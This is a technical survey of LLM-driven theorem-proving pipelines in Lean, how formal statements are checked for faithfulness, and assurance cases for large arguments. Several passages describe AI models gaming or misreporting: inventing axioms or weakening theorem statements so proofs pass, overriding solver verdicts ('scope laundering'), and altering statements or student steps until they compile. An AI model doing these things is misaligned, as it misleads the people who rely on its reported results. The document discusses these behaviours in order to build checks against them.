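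### Outlines that pass without making progress

As with ordinary arguments, a writer can get an invalid step past the check by adding it as a premise. If the first outline had a third lemma, "if 2 and 6 divide N, then 12 divides N", also with `sorry` in place of a proof, the outline would compile even though that lemma is false.

*Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025) describes a system for Lean whose sample outline proves P(n) by assuming two lemmas, Q(n) and "Q(n) implies P(n)". This is reasonable if the second lemma is easier to prove than the theorem. But Lean accepts an outline of this form for any Q, so passing the check doesn't show whether Q was a good choice.

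An outline can also be circular. Davis shows one that GPT-5 wrote for the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Two of its five lemmas are identical and state that the product of all primes up to n exists. The next two state that this product plus one has a prime divisor, and that any such divisor is greater than n. The fifth states that for every n there is a larger prime, which is the theorem itself, and the outline derives the theorem from that lemma alone. Lean accepts this outline, but unless the system supplies the other four lemmas as hypotheses when it works on the fifth, it has to prove the original theorem without any help from the outline.

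Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, guard against such outlines with a score. Their system proves in Lean that programs meet their specifications. An outline must use every lemma it states, and the lemmas should be simpler than the goal. The difficulty d of a statement is the number of logical and program operators in it. For a goal G with lemmas L₁ to Lₖ,

difficulty of the lemmas = T × log(exp(d(L₁)/T) + … + exp(d(Lₖ)/T))

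score = 1 − (difficulty of the lemmas) / d(G), or 0 if that is negative.

The constant T controls how far the result exceeds the difficulty of the hardest lemma. An outline that Lean rejects scores 0.

One of their goals concerns a function that takes a list in which one number appears once and all the others twice, and returns the number that appears once. The goal has a difficulty of 18, and the two lemmas it is split into have difficulties of 7 and 8. With T set to 1 for illustration, the lemmas have a combined difficulty of 8.3 and the split scores 0.54. The circular outline for the primes would score 0, since one of its lemmas is as complex as the theorem.

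### From outline to proof

Current systems build on the outline check in a loop:

1. Sketch: a language model writes an informal proof and turns it into an outline.
2. Compile: Lean checks the outline, and the model uses the error messages to correct it.
3. Extract: the system turns each gap into a separate lemma.
4. Test: the system looks for signs that a lemma is false.
5. Prove: a model tries to prove each lemma. If it fails, the system writes an outline for that lemma and repeats the process.
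6. Reassemble: the system puts the proofs back into the outline and compiles the result.

*HILBERT* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) pairs a general language model with a smaller one trained to write Lean proofs. The system first tries four times to prove the theorem directly. If that fails, it searches Lean's mathematical library for useful theorems and tries up to four times to write an outline. In the experiments, it could split lemmas into further lemmas, up to five levels deep.

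One of its problems comes from a school competition. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is a whole number, and the task is to show that n = 42. Hilbert's outline uses these facts:

- the sum equals (41n + 42) / 42n
- 42n therefore divides 41n + 42
- the quotient can only be 1.

The rest of the proof is short, since 42n = 41n + 42 gives n = 42. The largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes whole proofs, failed on this problem in more than 8,000 attempts. Hilbert solved it with one level of splitting.

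Earlier systems mostly split a theorem only once. According to Davis, POETRY, which worked level by level in the proof assistant Isabelle, raised the longest proof found from 10 steps to 26. Gödel's Poetry adds backtracking, so if six corrections fail to produce a valid outline, it returns to an earlier theorem in the tree and splits that one differently. Varambally and colleagues also mention ProofCompass, which analyzes failed proof attempts to find intermediate lemmas worth proving.

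Qiu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MechMath*, produce the outline in a different way. Their system writes a complete Lean proof and tries to fix its errors for a few rounds. If errors remain, a program called the Sorrifier cuts them out:

1. It compiles the proof and picks one error.
2. It finds the smallest block of the proof that contains the error, such as the proof of a single `have` line.
3. It replaces that part with `sorry`. If the error is outside any such block, it cuts the proof off at the error and ends it with `sorry`.
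4. It compiles again and repeats until no errors remain.

Working on one error at a time matters because a single mistake in Lean can trigger many spurious errors further down. The Sorrifier kept an average of 74.5% of a proof's lines on one benchmark and 71.1% on another, though individual cases ranged from 5% to 98%.

Because of the third step of this procedure, an outline that comes out of the Sorrifier may compile even though its lemmas don't establish the theorem. In the first divisibility outline, the error is in the last line, outside the `have` lines. The Sorrifier would replace `omega` with `sorry`, and the file would then compile, leaving as its gap the false statement that 12 divides N whenever 2 and 6 do. A builder should check whether the final derivation contains a placeholder and, if so, treat that gap as the most doubtful lemma. Hilbert's instructions to its model forbid `sorry`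 there.

### Testing a lemma before proving it

A prover can spend hours on a false lemma, so it is worth looking for a counterexample first. Li and colleagues use a tool called quickcheck to try a lemma on random inputs. The lemma that 4 divides n(n + 1)(n + 2) fails whenever n leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so a random n refutes it a quarter of the time. Ten random values would refute it with a probability of about 94%.

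Some false lemmas would pass the outline check because they contradict themselves, and anything follows from a contradiction. Li and colleagues give the example of a lemma that a list is empty and also has a length greater than zero. This lemma would imply every theorem about the list.

Random testing works well for lists and whole numbers, where a program can compute whether a statement holds. It is much harder to apply to statements about real numbers. MechMath instead asks a language model whether each lemma is sound. In one case from the 2025 Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, the proof needed a lower bound for sin y. The surrounding proof compiled with a gap for the inequality

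y(π − y)/π ≤ 2y/π, for every y from 0 to π/2.

The model tried y = 0.5, which gives about 0.42 on the left and 0.32 on the right, so the inequality is false. The bound itself is true, and the system went back to find another way to prove it.

A counterexample proves a lemma false if its arithmetic is right, but a model can be wrong when it judges a lemma sound. Hilbert therefore first tries to prove each lemma with its smaller model, which takes little compute to run. A valid proof shows that the lemma is true. If four attempts fail, the larger model judges whether the lemma is correct. If it finds a fault, Hilbert revises the outline.

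Li and colleagues report how often each test rejected an outline on three sets of program-verification tasks.

| Tasks | Outlines that Lean rejected | Runs in which a lemma failed random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Verina | 59.4% | 46.4% |
| Clever | 44.9% | 31.8% |
| AlgoVeri | 52.8% | 32.6% |

The two columns can't be added because one counts outlines and the other counts runs, and a run contains many outlines. Both tests find many failures. But the first column includes outlines with broken Lean code, so it doesn't show how many had insufficient lemmas.

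Some of the failures in the last column were unavoidable. Random testing also refuted 47 of the 427 goals themselves, and any accepted outline of a false goal must contain a false lemma. A builder should run the same test on the theorem before outlining its proof.

### Why the reassembled proof needs another check

In an outline, a lemma can rely on everything stated above it. Once the system extracts the lemma, it has to list those hypotheses explicitly, and it may get them wrong.

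If we add the hypothesis that n is even, the claim about 12 becomes true and the second outline works. The proof that 4 divides N then depends on this hypothesis. The table shows what can happen when a system extracts that lemma.

| Extracted lemma | Can anyone prove it? | Does it fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| If 2 divides n, then 4 divides N | Yes | Yes |
| 4 divides N | No, it fails for n = 1 | Yes |
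| If 4 divides n, then 4 divides N | Yes | No, n might be 2 |
| If 2 divides n, then 2 divides N | Yes | No, it proves too little |

A lemma that is missing a hypothesis is stronger than its gap in the outline requires. It still fits there, but it may be false, so the error appears when the system tests the lemma or tries to prove it. Varambally and colleagues list missing hypotheses among the common faults that their larger model finds at that stage. Another is subtraction of natural numbers, because Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0.

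An extra hypothesis or a weaker conclusion makes a lemma easier to prove, but even if the prover succeeds, the result doesn't fill the gap. This error shows up only when the lemmas are put back into the outline. Hilbert checks for it before trying to prove the lemmas, by compiling them, with `sorry` still in place of their proofs, together with a version of the outline that uses them.

The systems extract lemmas in different ways. Gödel's Poetry reads them from the syntax tree of the Lean code. Hilbert has a language model rewrite them, counts the `have` lines to check that none is missing, and compiles each one. Varambally and colleagues say that this is more reliable than parsing the code and lets the model leave out irrelevant hypotheses. Leaving those out helps the prover, but the model may also drop a hypothesis that the lemma needs.

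Qiu and colleagues found that their system extracted 3.05% of lemmas wrongly on the 2025 Putnam problems, 4.85% on four problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and 1.92% on a set of number theory problems. A language model judged the extractions, so the true rates could be higher. MechMath's Putnam proofs contain 14 lemmas on average. If each lemma had an independent 3.05% chance of being extracted wrongly, about 35% of 14-lemma proofs would contain at least one wrongly extracted lemma.

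New errors can also appear when the system joins the finished proofs. Two lemmas may have the same name, or the pasted text may have the wrong indentation, which matters in Lean. Gödel's Poetry inserts each proof by finding its placeholder's text and replacing it. Hilbert's published pseudocode joins the lemma proofs to the outline and returns the result without compiling it again, although the software may do so. Another compilation takes little computation compared with the rest of the process. It is also the only realistic way to check the result, since Hilbert's proofs of Putnam problems average 1,454 lines and the longest exceeds 15,000.

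### How much the outline check contributes

Systems that split theorems in this way do much better than direct attempts.

| System and test | Without splitting | With splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Hilbert on miniF2F | 75% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash on Verina, with GPT-5.2 Pro writing the outlines | 19.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B on Verina | 20.1% | 44.9% |
| Tan's system on a pilot set of programs | 46.2% | 69.2% |
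| MechMath on four Putnam problems | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Hilbert solved 242 of the 244 problems in MiniF2F, a set of school competition problems. The two middle rows on Verina use the method of Li and colleagues with other companies' models. Their own trained model reached 68.8% on Verina and 62.0% over all 427 tasks, or about 70% of the goals that random testing didn't refute. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) compares its system with a model that repairs its proof directly. The pilot set may be very small, since the percentages would fit 6 and 9 programs out of 13. On a larger set, the system solved 7 of 42 tasks that had remained unsolved.

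None of these comparisons isolates the outline check. Without splitting, Hilbert had four attempts per problem, while the full system could make thousands of model calls. Tan changed several components at once, including one that revises failed proofs. Li and colleagues swapped the models that split goals and prove lemmas, but kept the check throughout. They also warn that they didn't match computing budgets when comparing their system with other provers, the best of which solved 23.8% of the tasks.

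MechMath's experiment comes closest to testing an outline check, but it tests the Sorrifier instead. With a limit of 128 model calls per problem, writing a fresh proof each time solved none of the four problems, repeatedly repairing the same proof solved three, and the Sorrifier solved all four. On the hardest problem that both repeated repair and the Sorrifier solved, the Sorrifier cut the cost from $55.70 to $19.90. Four problems are too few for a firm conclusion. These two methods also used Lean's error messages to correct a proof, while the fresh attempts were independent of one another, so the feedback may explain much of their lead.

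A useful ablation would run the same system on the same budget with and without the early check. The check can save work, but it wouldn't change the number of false proofs, because the final compilation rejects invalid steps anyway. If half of all outlines are invalid, as Lean's rejection rates on the program tasks suggest, a system without the check would attempt the lemmas of about two outlines for every valid one. The saving would be smaller if many rejected outlines needed only minor corrections, or if most attempts at invalid outlines ended early because of a false lemma.

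Hilbert's failures give some idea of how hard it is to write a good outline. Varambally and colleagues ran Hilbert once on each of the 660 past Putnam competition problems in PutnamBench and recorded the last stage before each failure.

| Last stage reached | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an outline | 79 | 497 |
| Fitting the extracted lemmas into it | 81 | 68 |
| Proving the lemmas | 130 | 6 |

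With Gemini, 55% of failures occurred before the lemma-proving stage, compared with 99% for the weaker model. These figures include Lean errors of every kind, so they don't measure how often the lemmas were insufficient. But they suggest that someone building a pipeline with a weak model should improve its outlines first, because a better lemma prover would rarely be used.

Hilbert solved 55.9% of PutnamBench in that run and 70.0% when it could retry. It no longer holds the record, since Tan cites nearly 88% for Seed-Prover 1.5. MechMath solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, at an average cost of $18.50 each. Hilbert solved one with the same general-purpose model and budget, although MechMath's developers ran that comparison themselves. They also tested both systems on 40 number theory problems, following the test procedure of DreamProver, an agent that builds a library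 of reusable lemmas. MechMath proved 24 and Hilbert proved 16.

### The final check

A file that compiles can still fail to prove the theorem, so a pipeline should exclude three further problems:

- a remaining placeholder
- an added axiom, which is a statement that Lean accepts without proof
- a changed theorem statement.

Searching the text for `sorry` isn't enough. Suppose a model can't prove that 4 divides N and writes this line instead:

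```lean
axiom four_dvd (n : ℕ) : 4 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)
```

It can then use `four_dvd` to fill the gap in the second outline. Once it has also proved the lemma about 3, the file compiles without a warning and doesn't contain `sorry`, but the theorem is still false.

Lean has a command that exposes both problems:

```lean
#print axioms twelve_b
```

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used in the proofs of its lemmas. A remaining `sorry` appears as `sorryAx`, and an invented axiom appears under its own name, such as `four_dvd`. Sound proofs usually depend on some axioms too, because much of Lean's library uses a few standard ones, so the pipeline needs a list of permitted axioms. Li and colleagues allow three: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. They reject proofs that depend on `Lean.ofReduceBool` or `Lean.trustCompiler`,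 because these bypass the kernel, the small core program that checks each logical step.

The axiom report doesn't show whether the model changed the theorem. A model that can't prove the claim about 12 for every n could add the hypothesis that n is even. The proof would then be genuine and the list of axioms clean. Hilbert and MechMath both tell their models not to alter the statement, but an instruction is not a check. A program can test for this by keeping the original statement in a separate file and adding a line such as

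```lean
example (n : ℕ) : 12 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := submitted n
```

where `submitted` is the theorem that the model returned. If that theorem has an extra hypothesis or a weaker conclusion, the line doesn't compile.

The original definitions should be in a file that the model can't edit, along with the original statement, because the model could otherwise keep the theorem's wording and redefine one of its terms. Even then, the check shows only that the model proved the formal statement, which may not express what its author meant.

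## Checking that formal statements mean what was claimed

Formalisation is the translation of a sentence into a formal language. It happens before a proof assistant checks anything, and in an automated pipeline a language model usually does it.

### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

There are infinitely many primes, which means that for every number n there is a prime p larger than n. A faithful Lean version, with the proof left out, is

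```lean
theorem primes_a : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ n < p := by sorry
```

Here ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and". A model that mixes up the roles of n and p might write this instead:

```lean
theorem primes_b : ∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → ∃ n : ℕ, n < p :=
  fun p hp => ⟨0, hp.pos⟩
```

The second theorem means that every prime is larger than some number. Zero is smaller than every prime, so the proof takes one line. Lean accepts it, and the axiom report shows no problems. Comparing the result with the original formal statement wouldn't catch the error, because `primes_b` is the original formal statement. The pipeline would report that it had proved there are infinitely many primes.

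A mistranslation can also make a theorem false. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A Lean version needs the hypothesis that the set is nonempty, because the empty set is compact but has no point at which to attain a maximum. Without that hypothesis the statement is false, so a prover will waste time on it but won't produce a proof. Errors that weaken a statement are more dangerous because the prover succeeds, but proves less than was claimed.

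### Where translation enters

In a pipeline that starts from a formal theorem, a model writes the lemmas directly in Lean, so it doesn't matter if a lemma differs from its informal plan, as long as the outline still compiles. People therefore only have to check that the original theorem and the definitions it uses match the claim as stated in ordinary language.

A fact-checker that uses a logic solver has to translate every leaf and its evidence into logic. If "ridership" in the leaf and "passenger journeys" in the evidence become different symbols, the solver can't connect them. An argument in prose needs a translation at every step, and each phrase has to keep the same symbol throughout.

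Kekatos and colleagues found no work that formally specifies how to put a claim into checkable form. Tools that rewrite a claim so it can be understood on its own identify what words such as "it" refer to, but not which time period or measure the speaker meant.

### Ways to test a translation

The simplest test is to translate the formula back into words and compare the result with the original. A model given the formula in `primes_b` but not the original should translate it as "every prime is larger than some natural number", which is a different claim. The input should also leave out the theorem's name, because a name like `infinitely_many_primes` could lead the model to output the textbook theorem instead of translating the formula.

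In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) describe a system that formalises a rule, translates the formula back into English, and formalises that English. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a language model picks the step that went wrong and redoes it, for up to three rounds. They tested the system on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. A separate entailment model, which compared each rule with its back-translation, found 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning in the rules that failed the solver's check as in those that passed.

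But the second formalisation starts from the back-translated English, not the original. For the primes, it would start from "every prime is larger than some natural number" and produce `primes_b` again, so the solver would find the two formulas equivalent. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that both formulas can have the same wrong meaning. Comparing the original English with the back-translation would expose this error, but they used that comparison only to analyse their results, and a builder should make it part of the check.

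Two models that each work from the original sentence are less likely to make the same random slip. If one writes `primes_a` and the other `primes_b`, a reader knows to look closer. But a proof that the two versions are equivalent can be misleading. Both `primes_a` and `primes_b` are true, so a prover can "derive" the first from the second without using the second, by citing the library's proof that there are infinitely many primes. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a version of the BEq equivalence test that checks that each proof uses the statement it starts from.

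Another option is to test the formula on cases with known answers. "There are infinitely many even primes" is false, because 2 is the only one. Restricting `primes_b` to even primes gives "for every even prime p there is a smaller number", which is provable, so `primes_b` can't have the intended meaning. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) describes a more systematic version that checks implications in both directions between the formal statement and a prepared set of auxiliary theorems.

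A prover can also try to prove the negation of a translation. This exposes false translations, such as the theorem about maxima without its hypothesis. It doesn't catch `primes_b`, because that statement is true, so an unexpectedly short proof is a better warning in that case.

Finally, an expert can read the formal statement. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) instructs evaluators to also read the definitions behind the statement, and to judge whether it matches the original regardless of whether it is true.

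| Check | Does it expose `primes_b`? | Does it expose the missing "nonempty"? |
|---|---|---|
| Translating back and comparing | Yes | Probably not, since the original sentence omits the word too |
| Proving two formalisations equivalent | Yes, if the other version is right | Yes, if the other version has the hypothesis |
| Testing known cases | Yes, with even primes | Yes, with the empty set |
| Proving the negation | No | Yes |
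| Expert reading | It should | It should |

### How often translations fail

Zhang and colleagues measured how often Lean translations compile but don't match the meaning of their source. They had an agent, GPT-5.2 with a search tool and feedback from Lean, translate 227 statements from university textbooks, and 198 of the translations compiled. Two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then graded each of these out of ten, and 131 received at least a nine from both. Three people reviewed the other 67, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed 54 as mistranslations. At least 27% of the translations that compiled were therefore wrong.

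Feedback from Lean accounted for most of the increase in the number of statements that compiled, but nearly half of those additional statements failed the judges' test. A model can remove an error by changing what the statement means.

Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, accepted 83% of the translations by each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of those it had written itself without tools. A further review classed only 4 of the two newer models' 54 rejected translations as mistranslations. That review did not check the accepted translations, and Claude Opus 5.5 was one of its two reviewers, so it was partly judging its own work.

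These rates apply less well as the text gets harder. In a pilot study, *The Faithfulness Gap* found that 19% of one system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way.

The table shows how well several tests did.

| Test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both judging models give at least 9 out of 10 | 59 outputs of another system, Aristotle | Agreed with most reviewers on 91.5% |
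| LeanScorer, an earlier test that uses a language model | The same 59 | Agreed on 76.3% |
| BEq's proof of equivalence | 183 pairs that the judges had accepted | Proved 62% equivalent |
| *SHADOWBENCH*'s auxiliary theorems | Its own benchmark | Agreed with experts on 98.8% |

The two-judge test rarely accepts a bad translation. People confirmed 44 of its 46 acceptances in this sample, but only 10 of its 13 rejections. Pairs of reviewers agreed with each other on 76% to 91% of cases, so no test could match all of them.

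BEq left 38% of the pairs undecided. These pairs may still be equivalent, since the search for a proof may have stopped too early. *SHADOWBENCH* has the highest agreement, but somebody has to prepare suitable theorems for each statement, so it suits a benchmark better than a stream of new claims.

Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of their 227 original statements as false as written or missing context. Fixing such a statement during translation produces a better theorem but an unfaithful translation, so a pipeline should report the change.

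### Contracts and unstated assumptions

Legal text depends heavily on what is left unstated. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied non-disclosure agreements from the ContractNLI dataset, in which lawyers' readings determine whether a clause supports a statement. They relabelled several hundred examples by strict entailment, which moved 71 from "entailment" to "neutral" and 18 from "contradiction" to "neutral".

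For example, one clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". The label for the statement that confidential information may include spoken information changed to neutral, because the statement follows from the clause only if we assume that speaking is a form of disclosure. Two annotators agreed on 81% of labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether an example was entailment or neutral.

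Five language models then classified the examples in three ways. They answered directly, they translated the text into logic and reported a verdict, or they translated it and the solver Z3 gave the verdict. Always answering "neutral" would score 48%.

| Model | Direct answer | Model's verdict after translation | Solver's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
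| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

The solver did worse than the model's own verdict in every row. Broken code explains part of the gap. DeepSeek's code was unusable in 24% of cases, and without those cases its solver accuracy would be about 59%. The figures for Claude need some caution because the paper's breakdown of its wrong labels under the solver adds up to 12% of cases, while the table implies 25.5%.

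A more serious problem appeared in the second condition, where the prompt told the model to run the solver. Models often reported "entailment" or "contradiction" when the solver returned "neutral" for the same formulas, which Wang and colleagues call scope laundering. It occurred in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% without invalid inputs). A builder can prevent it by running the solver in ordinary code and never accepting a model's report of the result.

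Running the solver doesn't ensure that the translation is correct. In one case, a contract clause required the parties to return materials on request, and the question was whether the recipient was allowed to keep some information afterwards. The model's translation added axioms, absent from the clause, about permissions and about obligations that continue after the contract ends. The prompt may have encouraged these additions by asking for background assumptions.

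Wang and colleagues propose, but have not tested, using the solver to find the smallest set of assumptions that would change the verdict from "neutral". A lawyer could then accept or reject those assumptions instead of rereading the whole translation.

### Translating an argument step by step

*Beyond Correctness* uses formal logic to check every step of a language model's reasoning. GPT-4o translates the premises, steps and conclusion into logic together, which helps it use the same symbols throughout. The automatic prover Vampire then tries to prove either each step or its negation from the premises.

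- If it proves the step, the step is true.
- If it proves the negation, the step is false.
- If it proves neither, the step is unknown.
- If it proves both, the translated premises contradict each other.

The tests covered 10,830 pieces of reasoning from ten models. Two of the three sources, ProntoQA-OOD and ProofWriter, consist of simple sentences in fixed patterns, and the system failed on about 1% of those. The third, FOLIO, has human-written sentences, and the system failed on 32%.

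In a sample of translations that ran, the system labelled steps on FOLIO with a macro-F1 of 84. GPT-4o scored 45 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 38 when they judged the steps directly. The prover therefore improves the labelling considerably when the translation works.

Most failures came from the translation. The model turned "or" into "and", used two symbols for "referee observer", or left out a fact that the argument needed. On FOLIO, 88% of the translated premises were logically equivalent to the reference formulas. If an argument needs three premises and errors are independent, all three would be right 69% of the time.

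A user would not see most of these failures. During the tests, the system compared the prover's verdict on each conclusion with the known answer and translated again if they differed, for up to three attempts. A deployed checker can't do this because it has no known answer. The published rates imply that the prover couldn't run the formulas in about 4% of FOLIO cases, and that in another 28% it ran them but its verdict contradicted the answer key. The answer key was wrong in some of those cases, but in the rest a user would get a wrong verdict that looked like any other.

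Before formalising anything, the system also removes steps with expressions such as "possible" or "not necessarily", because they are hard to translate. This avoids some bad formulas, but any faulty inference in the removed steps goes unchecked.

*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). The overall rate is only 3.5%, but more than half of the unfaithful translations were of incorrect steps, where a checker needs accuracy.

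Automatic correction caused 12 of these 40 unfaithful translations. When a student forgot to transpose a matrix, the product had incompatible dimensions and didn't compile in Lean. The system kept revising the formula until it compiled, which corrected the student's mistake despite an instruction in the prompt to preserve mistakes. If a step won't compile as written, the pipeline should show the student that it failed.

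Vague steps caused the other main group of errors. The system translated some of them into stronger claims than the student seemed to intend. *LeanSide* also lists trivial steps and steps that don't state a proposition, presumably ones like "we now consider the second case". It would be safer to give all of these a separate label, "not formalised", provided the final report counts them as unchecked.

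### Why VeriFin accepted no wrong figures

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) reports a much better result for financial figures. In its main test, a language model answered 600 questions about company filings and got 92 wrong. VeriFin accepted none of the 92 wrong answers, while four other methods accepted between 6 and 92 of them.

The system relies on XBRL, a format in which companies label each figure in a filing with its meaning, period and unit. One example is a question about Apple's total operating expenses in the 2025 financial year.

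1. A language model proposes which figures and which formula the question needs.
2. A program looks up the figures in the filing: 34,550 million dollars for research and development, and 27,601 million for selling and administration.
3. The program looks for the formula in the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions. If it finds no clear formula, it gives no verdict.
4. Z3 computes the total, 62,151 million, and accepts the answer only if it is within half a million of that.

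The narrow tolerance explains much of the result. If a mistranslation makes the program use the wrong year, a wrong answer passes only if it almost exactly matches the mistaken total, so a bad translation usually leads to rejecting a correct answer. The table shows this for four of the six models that answered the 600 questions.

| Source of the answers | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | No verdict |
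|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 560 | 37 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 92 | 455 | 46 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 231 | 304 | 63 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 482 | 35 | 73 | 10 |

VeriFin rejected two thirds of the correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5.5 gave only three wrong answers, and two of the other methods also caught them. Zero errors out of 92 is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

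The protection fails if the answer and the check contain the same mistake. Hall and colleagues found a case in which the system compared a correct answer for 2025 with figures for 2026. An answer that also used the 2026 figures would have passed.

The questions also suited the method, since Hall and colleagues built them from calculations set out in the filings. The system gave no verdict on 18% to 51% of questions from two other datasets. The result therefore applies to claims about a single number, computed by an agreed formula from labelled figures. "Ridership rose 20 per cent" could be such a claim if the transport authority published its counts as labelled figures, but there is no agreed formula for checking "The fare cut caused the rise".

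*FinVerify* (2026) tests a related system, partly on VeriFin's published answers, and warns that an accepted claim is not an audit opinion. The system sends the problems it flags to a human reviewer.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

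For those results, a reader can confirm that the formal theorem holds by compiling the file and checking its axioms, without following the proof. The reader still has to compare the theorem with the manuscript's claim. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, one claimed result is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. A reader of a Lean proof of this would need to confirm that the file uses the standard zeta function, that the inequality covers the whole region, and that no extra hypothesis limits the theorem.

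A Lean proof doesn't certify the manuscript's written argument, which could contain a mistake that the formal proof avoids. Lean also doesn't check whether the result is new or important, or whether the manuscript explains it well enough for others to build on.

The remaining 58% of main results have only a written argument. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version could contain problems.

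Errors appeared within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Neither Mint nor Techno-Science reports whether any of the 17 had a Lean version. Lean would reject a proof that depended on a sign error, but it could accept a correct proof of a theorem with the wrong hypotheses.

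Outside checking has barely begun. OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about how to release the work, but the group has not endorsed the findings. OpenAI has promised more Lean versions and funding for workshops where researchers can examine the results.

It also matters who writes the formal statements. For an earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the company helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and takes responsibility for their correctness. If OpenAI did the same in October, one organisation produced both the claims and their formal translations. An outside mathematician could then help most by reading the formal statements and definitions first, which takes far less time than reading the proofs.

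## Checking arguments too large for one reader

Some arguments have so many steps that nobody can check every split. Safety engineers have worked with such arguments for decades, and AI researchers hope to use them to supervise systems whose work is too complex for a person to judge directly.

### Assurance cases and side-claims

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will work as intended. The best-known kind is the safety case. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, trace the safety case to a British committee of the 1970s, which observed that detailed rules encouraged companies to comply without thinking. Britain began requiring companies to assess their own risks and choose suitable controls. Railways, offshore oil and gas installations and the defence industry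 now use safety cases.

The argument forms a tree. Engineers split a top claim, such as "the train is safe", into sub-claims, often one for each component or hazard, and keep splitting until they reach leaves that a test report or other evidence can support directly. Often the sub-claims support the parent claim without entailing it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want every finished step to be deductive, so that the parent must be true if the sub-claims are.

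One of their examples is the claim that a test process is sound. It has three sub-claims:

- the oracle, which decides whether each test result is correct, is sound
- the test procedure is sound
- the software that the engineers tested is the actual software.

All three could be true while the process is unsound for some fourth reason. The engineers therefore add a side-claim that these three conditions cover every threat to its soundness. This side-claim needs its own evidence, similar to the analysis engineers use to show they have found all of a system's hazards. If they don't have that evidence yet, they can enter a side-claim that reads "something missing here" and leave it unsupported. Like `sorry` in a Lean outline, this placeholder lets work continue but keeps the gap visible.

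Bloomfield and Rushby also test whether the evidence for a leaf can distinguish the claim from its negation. For a claim c and evidence e, one measure is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

Suppose the oracle did well on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed. It might have done equally well then whether or not it is sound now, so the measure is zero and the earlier result is no evidence that the oracle is sound now. Similarly, a report that ridership rose after a fare cut is weak evidence that the cut caused the rise if ridership would probably have risen anyway.

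### Why confidence is hard to calculate

If every step is deductive and the leaves are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidences in the leaves, as in a pipeline that requires every leaf to pass. If the leaves are not independent, doubt about the top claim (1 minus confidence) can be as large as the sum of the doubts about the leaves. For twenty leaves at 0.95 confidence, that sum is 1, so the guaranteed minimum confidence in the top claim is 0.

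Adding the doubts isn't safe when a step isn't deductive, although Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend it in that case. Someone can be certain that the city cut fares and that ridership rose, so the doubts add up to zero, and still doubt that the fare cut caused the rise. The sum has to include the doubt about the missing side-claim, which is the hardest to estimate.

Graydon and Holloway examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in such arguments. Only two came with any empirical assessment. For nine of the methods, they found a case that produced an implausible result, altering the developers' own example where possible. They concluded that these methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

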